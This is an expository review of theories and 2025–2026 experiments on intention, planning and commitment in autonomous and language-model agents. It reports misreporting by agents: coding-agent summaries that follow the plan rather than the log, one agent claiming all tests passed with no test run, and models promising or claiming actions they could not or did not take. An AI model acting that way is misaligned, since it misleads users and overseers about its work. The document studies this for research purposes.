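Programs built on Bratman's theory store an agent's intentions explicitly, so a researcher can read them directly. Systems that learn from data usually have no such store. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) propose a way to look for evidence of intention in such a system's behaviour. For example, they ask whether a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian was acting to bring about the collision.

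They model the situation as a Markov decision process and treat the car as following a policy, a rule that selects an action in each state. A computer then calculates three probabilities from a given state: the chance of a collision under the car's own policy, P(car), and the lowest and highest chances under any policy in a comparison set, P(min) and P(max). The comparison set can leave out unrealistic policies, such as stopping on an empty road. The intention quotient is:

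(P(car) − P(min)) / (P(max) − P(min))

The score is 0 if the car does as much as any policy could to avoid the collision, and 1 if it does as much as any policy could to cause it. The scope of agency, P(max) − P(min), measures how much the car's choices can change the probability of a collision.

Suppose the most careful driving would give a 5% chance of a collision, the most dangerous 85%, and the car's own policy 69%. The quotient is (0.69 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.8. A moment later the car is on ice, and the three chances are 88%, 92% and 89%. The quotient is now 0.25, but it is weak evidence because the scope of agency is only 0.04. Over a sequence of states, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients, weighting each by its scope, which here gives (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.25) / (0.8 + 0.04), or about 0.77.

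The investigator sets thresholds in advance. A high quotient counts as evidence of intentional behaviour and a low one as evidence against it, as long as the average scope of agency is large enough. If the result is unclear, the investigator examines similar scenarios, such as one in which the pedestrian was visible earlier. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, presents the measure as a way to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system causes unintended harm.

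The quotient measures an agent's aim, not its commitment. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say they use "intention" in a restricted sense, for the state of the world the agent plans towards. An optimiser that walks to A because A is currently best gets the same quotient as an agent that walks there because it decided to yesterday. The basic method also assumes that the policy has no memory, so an earlier decision can make a difference only if the investigator includes it in the state description.

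The quotient can mislead even as a measure of aim, because it can be high for a side effect the agent doesn't intend. If Ruth's front door always wakes the neighbour when she leaves for the train, and nothing else would wake him, then leaving makes his waking as likely as possible. Her quotient for waking him is therefore 1, though she has no wish to wake him.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that handles this case better. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to cause the outcome too.

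In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the insurance money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start it, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. Similarly, Ruth doesn't intend to wake the neighbour, because she would still leave for the train if the neighbour were going to wake up anyway.

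The definition also covers means. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because if it were sure to have them anyway, it could skip that step. Sometimes no single outcome is reason enough for an action. Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and get a tax deduction, and none of these alone would persuade her. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed anyway, would make not giving just as good. That set contains all three benefits but not the newsletter the charity also sends her.

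This is close to what Anscombe meant by the intention with which someone acts. Ward and colleagues distinguish it from an intention for the future, and their model contains only one decision, although this may be the choice of a whole policy. The model can identify the robot's reasons for getting beans, but it doesn't cover whether the robot would continue with its plan if tea became slightly better than coffee.

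They also give a version that relies only on behaviour, which researchers can apply without knowing what an agent believes or values. It agrees with their main definition if the agent is "robustly optimal", which roughly means that it also chooses optimally when its circumstances change. An agent that goes on to A when B is worth 2 more isn't optimal by the values we gave it. We could count it as optimal by supposing that A is worth at least 2 more to it than we thought, but that would treat the effect of its earlier decision as a preference.

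Both measures could still help test for commitment if researchers used them to check what an agent is aiming at before and after B becomes slightly better, while keeping replanning free. If the agent kept aiming at A, they would have some evidence that its earlier choice still mattered.

### Plans as simulations of reward

The 2026 conference abstract *Plans, Planning, and Intention* challenges the idea that people first settle on an end and then look for means. It draws on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how valuable its actions are. Some of these agents also learn a model of what their actions lead to, and use it to simulate the results of different sequences of actions before choosing one. According to the abstract, planning is this simulation.

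The evidence comes from tasks in which an early choice affects which options a person gets later. Suppose the left door leads to a red room 70% of the time and a blue room 30% of the time, while the right door reverses these chances. The best option in the red room gives an average reward of 0.8, and the best in the blue room gives 0.2. The expected reward is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 for the left door and 0.38 for the right. If the average reward from the blue room's best option rises to 0.9, the expected reward becomes 0.83 for the left door and 0.87 for the right, so a person who plans ahead should switch to the right door. People's first choices in such tasks respond to both the chances and the later rewards.

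According to the abstract, this undermines two of Bratman's claims. The first is that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning. If planning is deliberation by simulation, the intention can at best arise along with the plan. The second is that an intention shifts people from thinking about ends to thinking about means. In a simulation, a person compares whole courses of action, so she selects the means and the end together. This applies at every level of detail, from deciding to get a drink to choosing how to reach for it.

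If this is right, Ruth did not have a settled plan on Monday evening that lacked only the details. When she compared trains on Tuesday, she was still working out whether the trip was worth making. A partial plan would be an unfinished simulation, and the filter of admissibility would have no special role, since an option that clashed with the trip would get a lower value rather than being ruled out.

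But the experiments with linked choices mainly show that people consider means when they choose ends. Bratman can accept that, because Ruth may well have looked at the timetable on Sunday to help her decide. To refute him, an experiment would have to show that people keep comparing ends after choosing one. The navigation experiments are closer to that test. Most people in them did not switch when the other restaurant became slightly better, whereas a reward-based planning model always did.

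Supporters of the simulation view could explain this by adding a penalty for replanning. They could also appeal to options, the reinforcement learning term for sequences of actions that an agent can select as a single unit. If "go to restaurant A" were an option, a program could run it to its end before choosing again, so it would keep going after a push, as most of the students did. But this makes an option look much like an intention. An agent that ran the option to its end whatever happened would keep walking towards a restaurant that had closed, so the programmer would still have to decide when the agent may stop, as Cohen and Levesque did for persistent goals.

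## Tests of commitment in language-model agents, 2025 and 2026

Programmers do not write stopping rules of this kind for language models. A language model is a program that learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as commands for searching and editing files, and letting it work on a task over many steps. These agents often write plans and promises to do things later, but their design does not guarantee that a plan will affect what they do next.

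### Where a plan could be

An adopted plan might be a list of steps in the agent's working text (everything it has read and written so far in the task). It might be a promise to a user, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow". Or it might be a pattern of activity inside the model that forms before it writes the words that carry out the plan.

A written plan is operative only if the agent would have acted differently without it. Otherwise it is idle, even if the agent follows it. Suppose a coding agent writes that it will read a file, change it and run the tests, and then does all three. Many programmers would fix a bug in that order, and the model was trained on a great deal of programmers' writing, so it might have taken the same steps without a plan. In that case, the plan accurately predicted the agent's actions but did not affect them.

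Written reasoning can also come after the choice it seems to explain. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which researchers biased models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. A written plan might likewise justify a choice already made.

An agent's plan can be operative without showing in its behavior. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper without experiments, points out that a standing intention can lie dormant. A test therefore has to put the agent in a situation where having the plan would change what it does.

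### Plans that coding agents drop

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which coding agents worked for real developers. Claude Code accounted for 82.9% of the sessions. The researchers compared what the agents planned, what they did and what they reported afterwards, sorting all three into six types of action, such as reading, writing and executing.

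Their measure of divergence is the share of planned steps that don't appear in the log in the planned order, ignoring other actions in between. If an agent plans to read, write and run tests, but only reads and writes, its divergence is 1/3. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan and a log, average divergence was 0.357, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps.

These figures are rough. An agent that planned to edit one file but edited another counts as having followed its plan, because both actions are writing. On the other hand, some steps that look abandoned may never have been planned. The researchers used a language model to extract plans from the agents' prose, and when they checked 171 of the extracted steps by hand, the agents hadn't stated 33 of them.

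An agent may also have a good reason to drop a step. A committed agent that plans to rewrite a function and then finds the bug somewhere else would keep its goal of fixing the bug but change the means, as Ruth would by taking a coach. How far agents departed from their plans didn't predict whether developers later changed their code, which suggests that many departures were harmless. But the study didn't test why agents dropped steps, so it can't distinguish sensible revision from losing track of the plan. It also didn't show whether a plan kept an agent from considering other options.

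The agents' plans may have influenced their reports more than their actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich scored each report by how much better it matched the plan than the log of the agent's actions, and found that the score rose as agents departed further from their plans. Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic, because the score can be positive only when the agent has departed from its plan. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log. The researchers also acknowledge that models may simply base their summaries on the plan.

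The agents' reports are poor evidence of what they did. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although its log contained no test run.

### Promises without the means

A chatbot that promises to remind someone tomorrow may be unable to, because it won't run again until the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives that name to promises of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or setup can carry out.

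Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests, such as to remind the user about the rent or to say when a software test had finished. In one setup, the model had no tools. In the others, it had basic tools such as a clock, and in three of these it could also schedule actions, store memories or pass requests to human staff. Half of the runs included a short statement of what the model could do after its reply. They tested four models that anyone can download: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol separately.

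A reply failed if it made an empty promise, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or promised something possible without calling the tool needed for it. The failure rates for a general-purpose assistant were:

| Setup | Four downloadable models | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| No tools, no statement of what it can do | 45.9% | 4.4% |
| No tools, with the statement | 25.0% | 1.7% |
| Scheduling tool, no statement | 14.8% | 3% |

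The scheduling tool provides a small test of means-end coherence. A model that promises a reminder for nine o'clock has to schedule it before the reply ends, much as Ruth had to book by Wednesday night. When replies that mainly asked the user for details are excluded, the four models failed to make the necessary call for 7.6% of the promises they could have kept. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for 1.2%. It often asked for details before acting, which is reasonable when the user hasn't given a time.

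The statement of what the model can do tests whether its promises express intentions. If they do, the model should stop making them once it learns that it can't act later. The four models failed less often with the statement, but a quarter of their replies still failed. They may not have taken in the information, or "I'll remind you" may never have expressed an intention, since people usually write it when asked for a reminder. When the models had a scheduler, the statement made almost no difference to the failure rate.

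When the models had no tools, explicitly instructing them to schedule any action they promised or else decline lowered the failure rate by 40.6 percentage points. But when they had a scheduler, the same kind of instruction raised their rate of refusing feasible requests by 8.8 points. So the models became more cautious about promising without becoming much better at taking the steps needed to keep their promises.

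GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the replies, including its own. Two people checked a sample of its judgements, but only on replies from the other four models, where it tended to find too many failures. Even if every failure the checkers disputed was the judge's mistake, those models failed at least 31.5% of the time with no tools and no statement. Because the check left out GPT-6.1 Sol's own replies, we can't tell from it whether the model was easier on itself. The failure rate also depended on where the requests came from. With no tools and no statement, it was 51.7% for requests made from templates, which were just over half of the total, and 26.2% for requests taken from a collection of voice-assistant commands.

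Each test ended with a single reply, so it could show whether a model took the first necessary step but not whether it would have kept to a plan.

### Remembering to act later

An agent can't keep to a plan that it has forgotten. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right time. The agents went through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, an agent chose an everyday activity, such as making coffee, and decided whether any earlier task was now due. The menu included both real and false tasks. Some tasks depended on a clock, an inbox or another source that the agent had to remember to check.

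The score, called F1, penalises both missed tasks and actions that weren't due. For example, an agent that does 60 tasks at the right time, misses 20 and takes 20 actions that weren't due scores 2 × 60 / (2 × 60 + 20 + 20) = 75%.

Liu and Gabriel compared eight models in eight setups. In the best setup, the agent could turn on periodic reminders to check for hidden information. The models averaged 65.1% in this setup. The abstract reports the 65.1% average as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent, but in the detailed results GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in this setup.

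Another setup gave the agent a running list of its pending tasks, which it updated at every step. This comes close to testing whether a written plan affects what an agent does, because the same models also ran without the list. The average score rose from 60.0% to 62.8% with the list, mostly because agents did fewer things that weren't due. The effect varied by model. Mistral Small improved from 52.6% to 63.4%, GPT-5.4 barely changed, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 78.9% to 74.8%.

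The list didn't help agents with tasks they had to remember from one day to a later one. They did 44.6% of these at the right time without the list and 37.5% with it. The week had only seven such tasks, so across the eight models the difference is 25 successes versus 21, which may be chance.

The experiment also tested whether agents changed their plans when tasks were cancelled, rescheduled or replaced during the week. Agents without extra help succeeded on 37.5% of the affected tasks, and the best setup reached 47.2%. These low scores don't distinguish agents that stuck to the old plan from agents that forgot it, since both would miss a rescheduled appointment.

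None of this shows that agents filter options as Bratman describes. Unlike Ruth's concert, the false tasks weren't attractive alternatives to something the agent had decided to do, and the scenario supplied the agent's intentions. Memory is only a precondition for commitment. If Ruth goes to the concert because she forgot about her trip, she hasn't reconsidered the trip.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

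Researchers have also used poems to look for plans inside models. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Maar and colleagues recount that the researchers found activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

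The researchers then changed this activity. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with other rhymes much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit", and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. They could also insert an unrelated word, such as "green", and make the model end the line with it.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) gives more details of the Anthropic study. The researchers found activity for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Inserting a word worked in 70% of 25 poems, and changing the same activity at other positions in the text had no effect.

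This looks more like means-end reasoning than anything in the agents' written plans, because the model seems to fix an end and then choose words that lead to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two requirements that match these two steps. A representation of a later word must cause the model to write both that word and a context that suits it.

Researchers found a very short plan in Qwen-3 models. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model must first write "an". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose the right article (parameters are the numbers adjusted during training). When the researchers suppressed the model's internal activity for "accountant", it became less likely to write "an", so that activity was helping to select the word before it.

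Couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger models use a new rhyme about 40% of the time by changing the models' internal activity at the end of the first line. But the rest of the second line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original wording did. These models mostly wrote the second line with little planning, and used the first line to choose a rhyme when they neared the end.

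Maar and colleagues were more positive, concluding that even small models plan. They tested 23 downloadable models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and found that changing activity at one position near the end of a couplet's first line affected both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They also removed the first line and the final word of a couplet and asked the model to complete the rest. Every model produced the original type of rhyme more often than chance.

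The completion test result has another possible explanation. A first line ending in "night" is likely to be followed by a line about darkness, which makes "light" a likely ending even if the model hasn't planned it. The changes to the model's activity are better evidence, but those made at the last word of the first line may alter how the model represents that word's sound. The model could then use the altered sound to choose each later word, as a step-by-step optimiser would, without having settled on an ending.

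Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tried to separate these possibilities. They found that, in the larger models, a simple statistical method could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, though with only five pairs of prompts, the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 78%. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which still based the rhyme on the last word of the first line.

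A plan represented inside a model can go unused, just as a written plan can. Information about the rhyme was present at the line break in all three models, but only Gemma-3-27B used it there.

Attempts to find the effect in smaller models have mostly failed or found something weaker. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 2B solved the rhyming task by improvising and switched between planning and improvising on programming problems. Jacopin at first reported a partial replication in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, where inserting a rhyme worked only at the last token before the model continued the text. A correction in July 2026 says that changes at the line break have no effect in these models. In one of Jacopin's examples, the model had only the final word left to write, so it had no intermediate words to plan.

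Jacopin describes these models as committing early to an answer that no later stage of processing corrects. This differs from the persistence Bratman has in mind because it happens while the model is producing a single token, when no news can arrive. Ruth's commitment matters because she hears about the concert on Wednesday, after she has made her plan.

### Plan or forecast?

Even the results for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B could come from a forecast of how the line will end. Such a forecast should help a model predict the earlier words in the line. If it predicts "rabbit" at the end, it should also predict words that often come before "rabbit". Changing the forecast would then change the intervening words, just as changing a weather forecast would change what we expect people to wear.

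The difficulty is that a language model's prediction of a line helps to produce that line, because the model writes what it predicts or something drawn from its predictions. Velleman's early theory of intention as a self-fulfilling expectation would fit this rather well, except that the theory assumes the agent wants to know what it is doing, and a model need not have that desire.

Anscombe's example of the shopper and the detective suggests a way to tell a planner from a forecaster. The experiments above mostly changed the end and observed the effect on the means, but researchers could do the reverse. Suppose a model has settled on "rabbit", and they make it write "His hunger was a powerful". A forecaster should now expect "habit". A planner might look for another way to reach "rabbit", perhaps by writing "need to catch the rabbit". But a planner might also reasonably switch, since "habit"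 rhymes just as well, so researchers would need many examples in which the model had a reason to prefer the original word.

Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test for another purpose. They steered a model towards a new rhyme while it wrote a second line, removed the line's last word, and let the model finish the line without steering. The Qwen-3 models returned to the first line's rhyme nearly 60% of the time. They kept the same end after the means had changed, but this doesn't require an adopted plan, because the first line was still in the context and the models could work out the rhyme again.

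### Other reasons for staying on course

Any test of persistence in a language-model agent has the same problem. If a coding agent starts fixing a slow program by method A and continues with A after method B turns out to be slightly better, it may be committed to A, or it may have continued for one of several other reasons.

It could be copying. The working text mentions A many times, and text that has been about A usually goes on being about A.

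An agent that sticks with plan A may be deferring to the user, treating A as an instruction because the user approved it. Deference can also make an agent switch plans, since it may take a user's remark that B is better as a request to change. If an experimenter reports B's advantage in a user message, they can't tell whether the agent is responding to the evidence or to the person.

It could also be reproducing the sunk-cost effect. People often persist with a project because of what they have already put into it, even when that can't be recovered, and a model trained on their writing may have learned to do the same. This effect differs from commitment because it should grow with past effort, while Ruth can be committed on Monday evening before she has done anything.

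### Deleting the plan midway

Researchers can test these explanations in an agent, but not in Ruth, by copying the agent's run partway through and changing one thing in each copy.

Suppose an agent chooses between two equally good methods, writes a plan for A and does some of the work. The researchers arrange matters so that finishing A takes ten more steps while doing B from the start takes nine. A test program reports this to the agent, so the news doesn't come from the user. An optimiser with no replanning costs would switch to B. The researchers then see how often each version of the agent stays with A:

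| Change to the copied run | If the agent copies | If it defers to the user | If it follows a sunk-cost pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the plan but keep the record of work | Stays less often | Little change | Little change |
| Replace the plan with one for B | Switches to B | Little change | Little change |
| Add that the user is happy with either method | Little change | Stays less often | Little change |
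| Remove the record of past work but leave ten steps to go | Little change | Little change | Stays less often |

For example, suppose 80 out of 100 copies stay with A when the plan is in view, but only 50 do when it has gone. The written plan was then operative in about 30 of the 100. If 80 still stay with A after the deletion, the plan was idle and something else explains their persistence. (These numbers are invented.)

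A drop after deletion wouldn't by itself show that the agent had merely been copying. When a language model rereads a shortened text, it recomputes its internal activity from what remains, so a plan recorded only in the deleted passage is lost unless the system has stored it elsewhere. A forgetful person who keeps her plans in a diary would also lose them if someone tore out the page, but she may be fully committed to them while the page is there.

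To tell whether an agent is committed to its written plan or only copying it, the researchers could leave the plan in place and block one of its steps. An agent that is only copying would tend to repeat the step or carry on as if it had worked, while a committed agent would look for another way to complete A. The researchers could then make A impossible and see whether the agent gives it up, as a committed one should. They could also reword the plan, because copying should depend more on the exact words than commitment does.

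To test for a filter of admissibility, the researchers could offer the agent a side task that conflicts with A and check in its written reasoning whether the agent considers the task's benefits before refusing. But a model may weigh options without writing anything down.

Deleting every trace of the plan would be difficult, because half-finished code, file names and comments can all reveal which method the agent had chosen. The agent might use them to reconstruct the plan. The researchers would therefore need to give the same unfinished files to a new agent that had never made the plan, and see how often it chose A.
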